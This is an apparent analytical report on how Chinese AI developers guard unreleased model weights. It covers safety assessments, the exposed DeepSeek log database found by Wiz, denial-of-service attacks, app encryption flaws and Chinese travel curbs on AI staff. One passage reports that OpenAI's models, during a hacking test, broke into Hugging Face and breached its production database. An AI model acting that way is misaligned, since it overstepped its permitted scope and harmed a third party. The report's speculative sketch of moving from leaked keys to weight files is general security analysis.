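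The report describes a few companies' work in more detail. iFlytek, known for speech recognition, inspected the code of its training platform, model-serving interfaces and administration pages, and ran penetration tests to look for ways to get into them without permission. Of the report's examples, this comes closest to protecting unreleased weights, because an intruder on a training platform might be able to reach the checkpoints. Tencent built a scanner that recognises 30 kinds of AI software component and checks them for known flaws. Alibaba has a body that oversees AI safety and a list of compliance points for its products, including model safety and the safety of personal information. DeepSeek appears in the report only as a model that others install and use.

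All these accounts come from the companies themselves. CAICT wrote that controlled trials and work with outside partners could in future help verify what companies disclose, which suggests that such checks were not yet routine. CAICT's own advice also gives little attention to theft during development. Its chapter on building models deals mainly with clean data, safe behaviour and testing, while its advice on encryption, multi-factor login and giving each user as little access as possible comes later, under deployment.

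CAICT also runs voluntary tests for companies. It invited them to register for the 2026 round, with testing in June and July and certificates afterwards, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. One test covers the trustworthiness of the platforms on which companies develop large models. A certificate from that test would be more informative about the security of unreleased checkpoints than the usual tests of a chatbot's answers, though how much more depends on what the testers examine.

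The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing threats from models that the company uses internally. It found that Alibaba has a two-layer strategy, with one layer run by the team that makes the Qwen models and the other by the group's security team. It lists no recent progress for DeepSeek. These findings don't show who may copy a checkpoint or whether anyone would notice the copying.

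The institute also urged all three companies to set up and publicise a whistleblowing policy, because it found no clear channel for whistleblowers at any of them. Such a channel is useful for security because an engineer who discovers that hundreds of colleagues can download an unreleased model may need to report it to someone above the manager who allowed it.

CAICT reported that information about AI flaws was scattered among companies and that each company had its own way of receiving reports, assessing them and fixing the flaws. It is building a national database of AI flaws with a process for independent researchers to submit what they find. That could help a researcher who doesn't know whom to contact at a small developer.

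### The Shanghai framework

A Chinese developer that wanted to publish a safety framework could draw on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, published it in July 2025. Elmgren and colleagues describe it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models, and treat it as the laboratory's own strategy for reducing risk. The two organisations also used it to assess the risks of various Chinese and foreign models, running some of the tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

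A developer can use such assessments to estimate how much harm a stolen checkpoint might do, and so how much effort to put into guarding it, but they don't measure how hard the checkpoint would be to steal.

The framework doesn't bind other developers, and the largest ones do not seem to have publicly adopted it. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though a company that had formally adopted this one could presumably have cited it as its own. Engineers at these companies may still use parts of it internally.

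### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies about twice a year on how responsibly they develop and deploy their models. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The evidence came from published material, such as research papers and benchmark results, and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Z.ai returned the questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

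| | Anthropic (highest overall) | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ | D- | D- | F |
| Score (an A+ is 4.3) | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Overall, December 2025 | C+ | D | D- | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
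| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

None of the 37 indicators has information security or weight protection as its title. The nearest ones cover rewards for finding flaws in a company's systems, user privacy, whistleblower protection, and the monitoring and control of models inside the company. The questionnaire has sections on whistleblowing, outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety teams and practices. A company could defend its training cluster very well and gain little in the grades.

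Between December 2025 and July 2026, Z.ai's grade fell from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. Part of the change could come from two indicators the institute added, one on how companies respond to major incidents and the other on military use of AI. Both are in the current harms domain, where DeepSeek earned one of its two grades above F, so they probably don't explain its drop on their own. The institute's summary doesn't link the drop to any lapse in security.

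### Whether a low grade means weak security

An index built largely on public evidence favours companies that publish a lot. A developer that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private looks much like one that never tests them. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for the most serious risks. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such findings. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment could therefore partly reflect a practice of not publishing results.

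Other evidence of testing exists but is hard to use. In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium and four lower, but it reports most results anonymously, so a company can take part in a demanding test without the public learning how it did.

Chinese rules also direct information to officials. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that regulation of the most advanced models depends mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. The law also requires holders of important data to send regulators yearly risk reports. Officials in Beijing may therefore have a good deal of information about DeepSeek's defences that reviewers abroad cannot see.

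A developer can also score poorly on disclosure when its practices are ordinary. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, gave DeepSeek 0 for explaining how it acquires training data. DeepSeek had said that the model underlying R1 learned from web pages and e-books, and that the company also licenses some data from other companies. The score covers only that explanation and doesn't measure how well DeepSeek protects the data.

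But Chinese companies' reticence cannot fully explain the grades. Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral also failed in July 2026, with lower scores than Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's questions and Alibaba did not, yet their scores differed by only 0.01. If openness mattered as much as the objection supposes, Z.ai's answers should have raised its score more. The institute also wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected China's regulatory environment, which means the reviewers gave them some credit for what the law requires, even where the companies had published little.

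DeepSeek and Alibaba also promised, in the fifth commitment of the Chinese pledge, to publish their safety and security measures, so it is fair to judge them on whether the public can find any. No company should publish a detailed description of its defences, but it could name the executive responsible for security or say that an outside auditor had inspected its training cluster, since neither would help a thief much.

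*Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's sheet tracking who has kept the Seoul promises, marks some signatories' frameworks as substantially implemented. The institute based that judgement on the companies' own answers to its questionnaire, so the same caution applies to these better grades.

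## The exposed DeepSeek database and other outside findings

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database. DeepSeek had just become famous and was already struggling with attacks on its servers. The database held logs, and nobody reported finding model weights in it, so it is only indirect evidence of how DeepSeek protects a model before release.

### The attacks of January 2025

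On the evening of 27 January, DeepSeek (2025) wrote on its status page that it was investigating a fault in the chatbot and the API. Less than three hours later it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and said it was limiting new registrations, though existing users could still log in. It marked the incident resolved on 8 February. DeepSeek did not say what kind of attacks these were or who launched them, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*.

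Two Chinese security companies, NSFOCUS and XLab, described denial-of-service attacks on DeepSeek, in which many machines send a server so much traffic that real users can't get through. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) lists three waves against the API between 25 and 27 January, averaging 35 minutes each. It also lists two longer waves against the chatbot, the first on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. When DeepSeek moved its services to a different internet address on 28 January, the attackers targeted the new address the same day.

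XLab saw the first attacks on 3 or 4 January, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). From 27 January the attackers mainly sent requests that imitated ordinary users, which are harder to filter out than floods of data. Early on 28 January XLab also recorded many attempts to guess passwords. Global Times reported in *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) that at least two botnets (networks of hijacked machines) joined the attacks on 30 January.

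NSFOCUS concluded that a professional team had probably planned the attacks, and it traced 20% of the machines involved to the United States, 17% to Britain and 9% to Australia. Those figures are weak evidence of who was responsible, because most of the waves NSFOCUS saw used reflection, in which an attacker sends small requests to servers around the world and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers send much larger replies to the victim, so the traffic comes from wherever those servers are. XLab traced all the password guessing to American addresses, but half of those addresses belonged to VPNs, which hide a user's location.

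A denial-of-service attack blocks a service without giving the attacker any files. Guessing a password can give access to files, but neither security company reported a successful guess. The database that Wiz found could be opened without a password.

### What Wiz found

Wiz, a cloud security company, began by surveying DeepSeek's public internet addresses. It found about 30 subdomains, the separately named parts of a company's web address. Most hosted harmless content such as the chatbot, the status page and the API documentation.

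The researchers then looked at ports, the numbered channels on which a server accepts connections. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but two of DeepSeek's subdomains also had ports 8123 and 9000 open. One subdomain's name began with "dev", which usually means a development system, and the other's was one usually given to part of a login process.

Both ports led to a ClickHouse database. ClickHouse is an open-source program for searching very large sets of records, and it includes a web page for typing queries. DeepSeek's copy required no password, so the researchers could use that page to list the database's tables. One table, log_stream, had more than a million entries, the oldest from 6 January. Wiz wrote that it found the database within minutes of starting.

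Software writes logs as it works so that engineers can trace faults later. DeepSeek's contained several kinds of record that an attacker could use:

| Record | What it was | Possible use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Users' conversations, unencrypted | Reading private messages, and working out who wrote them |
| API keys | Strings of characters that a program sends to prove it may use a service | Using the service as the key's owner until somebody cancels the key |
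| Internal endpoints | The names of interfaces inside DeepSeek's systems | Learning which services exist and which to attack next |
| Directory structures | The names and arrangement of folders on the servers | Guessing where passwords, settings or code might be |
| Operational details | Which service wrote an entry, and when | Learning how the services fit together |

It is unclear whose API keys these were, because Wiz did not name their owners. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* described them as users' tokens, while CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* listed API keys along with "cryptographic secrets". Ownership matters because a thief could use a customer's key to run up that customer's bill, whereas a key belonging to one of DeepSeek's own services might give access to other systems inside the company.

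The log was also rather small. Wiz published its report on 29 January, according to The Stack's *DeepSeek left API keys, plaintext logs exposed in easily found database*. Over the 23 days from 6 January to that date, a million entries average about 43,000 a day, or one every two seconds. That seems low for a chatbot at the top of Apple's download chart, especially since a single request can produce several entries. The table may have covered only part of DeepSeek's traffic, or a copy of the service used for testing.

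The database lacked a password, and DeepSeek's engineers had evidently also failed to configure their software to remove keys and messages before writing these log entries. Even if the database had required a password, every employee with access to the log could have seen users' conversations and working keys.

### What an intruder could have done

According to Wiz, anyone who connected had full control over database operations. An intruder could therefore probably have changed or deleted entries as well as read them, and could have used that control to hide their visit.

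ClickHouse can also read files from the disk of the server it runs on. Wiz warned that an attacker might have used this to take passwords and proprietary files, depending on how DeepSeek had configured ClickHouse. By default, ClickHouse limits this function to one folder, so the attack would have worked only if DeepSeek's engineers had loosened that limit or put something valuable in the folder.

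Wiz said it ran no intrusive queries beyond enumeration, meaning that it listed what the database contained and did not try to get further in. It must have read at least a few entries, because Silicon UK reported that the prompts Wiz saw were in Chinese. But by its own account, it did not try to extract files. Wiz was right not to, since reading a company's private files would have made the researchers intruders. As a result, though, nobody outside DeepSeek has tested whether the worst outcomes Wiz described were possible.

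### How DeepSeek closed the database

According to Silicon UK, Wiz did not know whom to tell, so it sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. It received no reply, but within half an hour the database was no longer open.

Other accounts give slightly different times for the closure. Futurism, citing WIRED's conversations with Wiz, puts it within an hour. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that it took "less than an hour" (Satter, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*). Only CyberScoop, which wrote "within hours", suggests a longer delay. These times probably all come from Wiz, since DeepSeek answered neither Reuters nor CyberScoop.

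Half an hour is fast, and suggests that somebody at DeepSeek read the messages, understood them and had the authority to act. The search for a contact reflects less well on the company. In Sabio's translation, Article 20 of China's regulation on network data security, which was already in force, requires companies that serve the public to set up a convenient channel for complaints and reports about data security and to publish how to use it. Wiz's researchers had found the database in minutes but did not find such a channel, if DeepSeek had one.

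### What outsiders still don't know

Nobody has established how long the database was open. CyberScoop reported that Wiz discovered it earlier in January, but Wiz's report gives no date. The oldest log entry, from 6 January, does not show when the database was opened, because DeepSeek could have opened it later with entries already in it, or opened it earlier and routinely deleted old logs.

It is also unknown whether anyone else accessed the database. Luttwak told Reuters he believed others had found it because it was so easy to find. He may well be right, since criminals and researchers run programs that constantly scan the internet for open databases. But he offered no evidence of an intruder, such as DeepSeek data for sale.

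DeepSeek was in a better position than outsiders to find out whether an intruder had accessed the database. ClickHouse normally records the queries it receives, and the network logs that Chinese law requires would show where connections came from. Unless an intruder had erased the evidence, engineers could have checked both within a day or so. None of the press reports includes a statement from DeepSeek about whether it checked or what it found.

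Wiz had a commercial reason to publicise its discovery. DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention that week, and the page carrying Wiz's report invites readers to book a product demonstration. Wiz also advises that security teams need to see all the tools their AI engineers use, which is a service it sells. But the central finding does not depend much on trusting Wiz, because the report gives the subdomains, the ports, the table and its columns, and DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz warned it.

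### Whom DeepSeek had to tell

In January 2025, three Chinese laws already required companies to report security failures, as Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures In China* explains. They were the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which covers leaks of personal information. A new regulation on network data security added more detail.

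Under Article 11 of that regulation, a company whose incident harms people's legitimate rights or interests must promptly tell them what happened, what the risks are and what it has done in response. It can use phone, text message, email or public announcement. If it finds signs of a crime, it must also report to the police or state security. The regulation sets no deadline for notifying the people affected, and Clifford Chance's *China Finally Has Its State Council Level Legislation for Data Security* (2024) suggests that companies may therefore have more time to do so, depending on the incident.

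Under the Personal Information Protection Law, as translated by CYRILLA, a company may decide not to notify people of a leak if its measures effectively avoid harm, though regulators can overrule it. DeepSeek could have tried to use this exception by arguing that it closed the database before anyone misused the records. That argument would work only if the company's access logs showed no other visitors, because closing the database would not have recovered a copy somebody had already taken.

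It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek told its users or the authorities about the exposed database. A report to a Chinese regulator would normally stay private, so the lack of press reports is weak evidence that the company broke the law. In *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, Nolan (2025) reports that privacy regulators in Italy and Ireland questioned DeepSeek that week about how it collected and used personal data. She does not connect their questions to the database.

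China has since set deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, under national measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. An ordinary company must report a serious incident to the provincial office of the internet regulator within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. According to CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the report must include the systems involved, the likely cause, the damage and any leads on the attacker. A company that can't establish all this in time may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. The company must submit a full analysis, including who was responsible, within 30 days of resolving the incident.

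Lawyers disagree about which incidents these deadlines cover. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) says they apply only to incidents rated "relatively major" or higher. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) agrees, and gives the leak of more than a million citizens' personal information as an example of a "relatively major" incident. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* argues that the deadlines apply to every incident. The translated text of the measures fits the first reading better, because it requires companies to classify incidents and then report those in the upper grades.

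If DeepSeek left the same database open today, the four-hour rule might not apply. A million log entries could come from far fewer than a million people. The measures also define an incident as an event that harms networks, systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. DeepSeek could argue that the open database was not an incident because only well-meaning researchers had visited it and it caused no harm. It could argue this even on Latham & Watkins' reading, under which the number of people affected would not matter.

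The penalties give a company some reason to report in doubtful cases. The measures let regulators reduce or waive a penalty if the company had taken proper precautions and reported correctly, and they increase the penalty if late or false reporting leads to significant harm. Under Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, a failure of protection that causes a large-scale leak carries a maximum fine of 2 million yuan, the same as under the Data Security Law. The managers responsible can each be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, which may matter more to them than the company's fine does to DeepSeek.

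A researcher in Wiz's position could now also use 12387, a hotline the measures set up for reporting incidents. The measures encourage individuals to report major ones. Using the hotline might get a quicker response from a company that doesn't answer its email, but it would also tell officials about an open database before the company had closed it.

### The phone apps

In February 2025 NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile software, reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some information about users and their devices without encryption. DeepSeek's developers had switched off an Apple protection that normally blocks unencrypted connections. NowSecure also found that the app used an outdated cipher, Triple DES, and that the developers had written the encryption key into the app.

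Writing a key into an app is a basic mistake, because every copy contains the same key and anyone who downloads the app can extract it. In the same month, SecurityScorecard, another American security company, found weak encryption in the Android version and keys written into its code.

These faults resemble the one in the logs, though they do not directly involve model weights. In both cases DeepSeek's engineers left secrets where outsiders could read them, in different products probably built by different people. That makes it less likely that the open database was one engineer's mistake. A company rushing to release an app might well take the same shortcuts with its internal tools, though it might also assign its best security engineers to the training cluster and leave the app to junior staff. NowSecure and SecurityScorecard also sell security services, so the caution about Wiz's motives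 applies to them.

### Comparable lapses at American companies

American developers have made similar mistakes. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a private API key on the code-sharing site GitHub. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have used it to query xAI's private models, including unreleased ones. The response was far slower than DeepSeek's. Researchers warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April.

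In the xAI case, a single key let its finder query unreleased models but, as far as is known, not download their weights. This access would still reveal what a coming model can do, and a competitor could collect the model's answers to train another model.

A much more serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability and breached its production database. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, a blog post that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, blames inadequate protections at OpenAI and a vulnerable database at Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that an attacker entered DeepSeek's database, as one did at Hugging Face.

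Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and in August OpenAI published a technical report alongside an independent investigation by METR, so outsiders can read how the attackers got in and what the companies say they have changed. DeepSeek's exposure was probably far less damaging, but the public knows about it only through the company that found it.

These comparisons depend on how closely outside researchers have examined each developer. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was suddenly in the news, and a less famous developer with the same fault could easily have escaped attention. A clean public record at Moonshot or Z.ai would be reassuring only if researchers had searched their systems as thoroughly.

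### From open logs to unreleased weights

DeepSeek's exposed logs do not by themselves show that it guards its unreleased weights badly. That would follow only if an attacker could use the logs to reach the weights, or if the carelessness that left the database open extended to the systems that hold them.

Wiz did not report finding weights, checkpoints or training code in the database. This is unsurprising, because developers store weights as very large files, and ClickHouse holds rows of short records. DeepSeek did have models worth stealing at the time, since R1's weights were private until 20 January. If the database was already open in the first half of the month, it was exposed while DeepSeek was preparing its most important release.

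DeepSeek has not described its network in enough detail for outsiders to know whether an intruder could have got from the logs to the machines holding those weights. A careful developer keeps the two on separate networks. Only the chatbot has to accept connections from the public, so engineers can block all traffic between it and the training cluster. If DeepSeek did this, an intruder could have read conversations and little else.

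Separating the training cluster would not be enough, however, because the machines that serve customers also need a copy of the weights, normally before launch for testing. An intruder who moved from the logs to those machines could take an unreleased model without reaching the training cluster. The risk lasts longer when a company offers a model to customers before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

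Leaked keys are the most plausible way an attacker could have gone from the logs to the model weights. Suppose one of DeepSeek's services used a key to fetch model files from storage, and the software wrote that key into the log. An attacker could copy the key, connect to the storage, use the directory names to find the right folder, and download the files. The attack would fail if the key belonged to a customer, had expired, or gave access only to unrelated files, or if the storage blocked connections from outside the company. Wiz tried none of this and did not report what the keys opened, so there is no direct evidence that this path existed.

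The argument from carelessness has somewhat better support. An open port, a missing password and unprotected keys in the logs are separate faults, and the penetration tests that DeepSeek had promised weeks earlier should have caught the first two. The faults in its apps also support the argument. But companies often protect their most valuable property better than their logs, and DeepSeek's founders came from a quantitative hedge fund, a business that depends on keeping its trading methods secret.

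The Wiz report is stronger evidence that DeepSeek guards its weights badly if companies that do so expose databases much more often than companies that guard their weights well. Suppose someone initially thought good and bad protection at DeepSeek equally likely. If badly protected companies leave a database open three times as often as well-protected ones, the report should raise the probability of bad protection from 50% to 75%. If the ratio is only one and a half, the probability should rise to 60%. Nobody has measured the real ratio. The lapses at xAI and OpenAI suggest that it may be fairly low, because well-funded companies make such mistakes too, though those companies may also guard their weights poorly.

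The finding is also almost two years old. Since then DeepSeek has released several generations of models and raised billions of dollars, enough to pay for a large security team. It has also become a more attractive target. The open database is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek neglected basic precautions in January 2025, but much weaker evidence about how well it protects its checkpoints now.

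## Travel restrictions on AI staff since March 2025

Much of DeepSeek's knowledge about training models is in its engineers' heads, where passwords can't protect it. Since early 2025, Chinese officials, and apparently DeepSeek itself, have limited where some of those engineers may travel. The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg did most of the original reporting, relying on unnamed sources. Other outlets mostly repeated their findings, so those articles add little independent evidence.

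### Advice to avoid the United States

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 (1 March in Asia) that Chinese authorities had told the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Reuters summary (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, were to visit the United States and its allies only if absolutely necessary. Anyone who went had to report their plans first and, on returning, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met.

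Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as they believed had happened when Canada held a Huawei executive at Washington's request. They also worried that American companies might acquire valuable technology, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

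Chinese officials advised AI executives against travelling to the US but did not ban them from going. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately answered Reuters' questions.

The Journal reported that an unnamed founder cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Liang's case is weaker evidence, because Reuters does not say in its summary that anyone told him to decline.

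### DeepSeek's passports and investors

Later in March, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek executives had in recent weeks forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people told the reporters that Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

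In its account of this report, the Indian broadcaster NDTV wrote that High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave China without approval.

NDTV's retelling also changed parts of The Information's report. The Information attributed the travel limits to company executives, while NDTV presented them as part of a government effort to stop leaks and departures. The Information described DeepSeek's status in China as "akin to national treasure", but NDTV said Xi Jinping's administration had given the company that label. NDTV also cited a journalist at The Verge, who cited three unnamed sources on the purpose of the limits. The Information had three sources for the limits themselves, so she may have been summarising its report rather than adding new evidence.

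The Decoder noted in March 2025 that the source of the restrictions was unconfirmed, and it is still unclear who ordered them. DeepSeek's executives may have acted on their own, since hedge fund managers are used to guarding trade secrets, or they may have passed on an official instruction. The Decoder also could not say how many people the restrictions covered, though DeepSeek then had only about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200. Nobody seems to have reported since then whether High-Flyer still holds the passports.

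The investor screening could also protect information. Serious investors ask about costs, plans and the next model, so a competitor or an intelligence service could pose as an investor to learn these things. Vetting people before their first meeting makes this harder, but it also gives officials influence over who owns the company. Gaining that influence may have been the main purpose, which would be consistent with the voting rights that a state-backed fund later received.

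### Official approval from May 2026

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported a stricter rule, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Government agencies had begun requiring some people who do advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling overseas. Those affected include startup founders, researchers and executives. Officials choose people by judging their importance to the country, not only by their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not know how widely the rule would apply. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment.

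Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the rule had been extended to some families. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval from Beijing even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said government departments had already notified several people, but it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the original list.

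The September report says that China has restricted travel at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek "since earlier this year". That may be right for the government's approval rule, but DeepSeek's own restrictions are more than a year older. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*, published in South Korea on 22 March 2025, reported that High-Flyer had confiscated passports. Accounts that date all the DeepSeek measures to 2026 conflate the company's restrictions with the government's.

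### Reporting a trip, asking permission and giving up a passport

Advice against travel, a requirement to report it and a requirement to get approval are three different measures, but reports often treat them as the same. For example, The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* says that the approval rule "isn't new" because officials had advised against trips to the US in 2025. Someone who had received that advice could still report a trip and go. According to Bloomberg's sources, some private-sector engineers had for some time had to report their travel plans without necessarily needing approval.

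| Measure | What the person must do | Whether they can still go | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell the authorities about a trip beforehand, and sometimes afterwards | Yes | AI executives and some engineers |
| Approval | Ask the authorities and wait for an answer | Only with permission | Selected people at private companies since 2026, and some of their families |
| Surrender of passport | Hand the passport to an employer | Only if the employer returns it | Some DeepSeek staff in March 2025 |
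| Formal exit ban | Nothing, because border officers enforce it | No | Two founders of the AI company Manus |

An engineer who needs approval to travel but still has a passport could try to leave without asking. Border officers' response would depend on whether an agency has sent the engineer's name to the immigration authorities. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that a public official who fails to get an employer's approval, or to return a passport to the employer's custody, usually faces only internal discipline. They add that an official is blocked at the border only after a competent authority has formally decided to bar them from leaving.

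Without a passport, an employee can't board most international flights, even if no official has barred the trip. Hong Kong and Macao might be exceptions, because mainland residents normally travel there on a separate permit. Accounts of the DeepSeek measure do not mention whether High-Flyer also collected those permits.

### What Chinese law allows

Existing law already allowed officials to keep an engineer in the country. Song and Guan explain that under Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, a citizen may not leave if central government departments decide that the departure may endanger national security or interests. This ground does not require any wrongdoing. Article 12 is the most plausible basis for the approval rule, though officials have not confirmed that they rely on it.

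In September 2026 the State Council added a narrower power. Article 4 of the new exit rules, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules, such as those on export controls or technology trade, in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this kind of ban. Bans on its other two grounds (passport fraud or illegal border crossing, and crimes committed abroad) last from six months to three years.

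Song and Guan conclude that officials may not ban someone from leaving the country solely because of their occupation or employer. Working on DeepSeek's next model would therefore not be enough for a ban under Article 4. But the approval list Bloomberg described includes people because their work is important, so it probably relies on Article 12 or on informal pressure.

It may be easy to break the technology rules by accident. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage, portable devices or even conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. A researcher who explained a controlled training method over dinner at a conference might risk an exit ban after returning home. In October, China proposed export controls on some models' weights and source code, as described in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over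 key tech* (2026). These controls would expose more AI staff to that risk.

Article 3 of the regulation also lets immigration officers ask for documents and electronic data to check why someone is travelling, and makes anyone who writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy. Officers could use these checks to catch an engineer who described a job interview in California as a holiday. They may refuse travel documents or departure to someone who lies, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026).

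Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge it. But the authority may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could probably find a reason to use this exception for staff at a leading AI company, who might then learn about the ban only at the airport.

According to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, a Taiwanese news report, officials said the rules were partly a response to people who had left China improperly and then illegally transferred technology abroad. The report adds that the authorities had often barred people from leaving before, with little transparency, and that the regulation gives this practice a clearer legal basis.

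Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, is more worried about the wording. He told AFP that the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders would understand them only after seeing cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). As of 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, had found neither detailed implementing rules nor any reported use of the technology ban.

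The State Secrets Law limits travel by staff who handle classified material, both during the job and for a period after they leave. Few people working on a public chatbot would be covered, so the law poorly explains the list, which officials compile by assessing each person's importance to the country, according to Bloomberg's sources.

The DeepSeek measure and the approval rule resemble an older practice in the state sector. State-owned enterprises commonly hold the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials, and Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers. Their families have faced similar limits, according to Bloomberg. The authorities now apply such rules to people at private companies, which is unusual.

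A private employer has weaker grounds for keeping someone's passport. China's Passport Law prohibits any organisation or person from illegally holding a passport. High-Flyer might argue that its employees agreed to the arrangement or that an official ordered it, but neither explanation has been confirmed.

### The Manus case

Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and later moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion, and the sale caused an outcry in China over the loss of technology and talent. While Chinese authorities investigated, they barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to unwind the deal and also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

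The authorities objected that Manus had moved abroad and was about to take its methods and staff to an American owner. Nobody in these accounts alleges that its founders stole files or broke into servers. Better computer security would not have prevented the move, but an exit ban gave the authorities leverage over the two people whose cooperation they probably needed most.

That leverage depended on the founders being in China. An exit ban can't bring back someone already in Singapore or recover technology that has already moved there. A Chinese founder abroad might therefore conclude from the case that it is safer not to visit China while selling a company.

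Bloomberg's sources said that the approval rule was not necessarily linked to Manus, although preventing technology leaks remained an important policy aim. The reported timing is consistent with their caution, since High-Flyer was already holding DeepSeek employees' passports in March 2025, long before Beijing ordered Meta to give up Manus.

### Which leaks the restrictions hinder

Travel restrictions probably work best at keeping American companies from hiring Chinese AI engineers, because an engineer's memory of failed experiments would be valuable to a rival and security software can't erase it. The simplest way for an American laboratory to learn how DeepSeek trained an unreleased model is to hire an engineer who worked on it. Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to experts at other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure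 approval*, but such an offer is much harder to accept if the engineer needs permission to leave China.

The restrictions also protect staff from coercion by foreign governments. Police abroad can detain a visiting executive, and border officers may search a laptop or phone. DeepSeek could address the searches more simply by sending employees abroad with devices that contain no company files, but staying home is the most reliable protection against detention.

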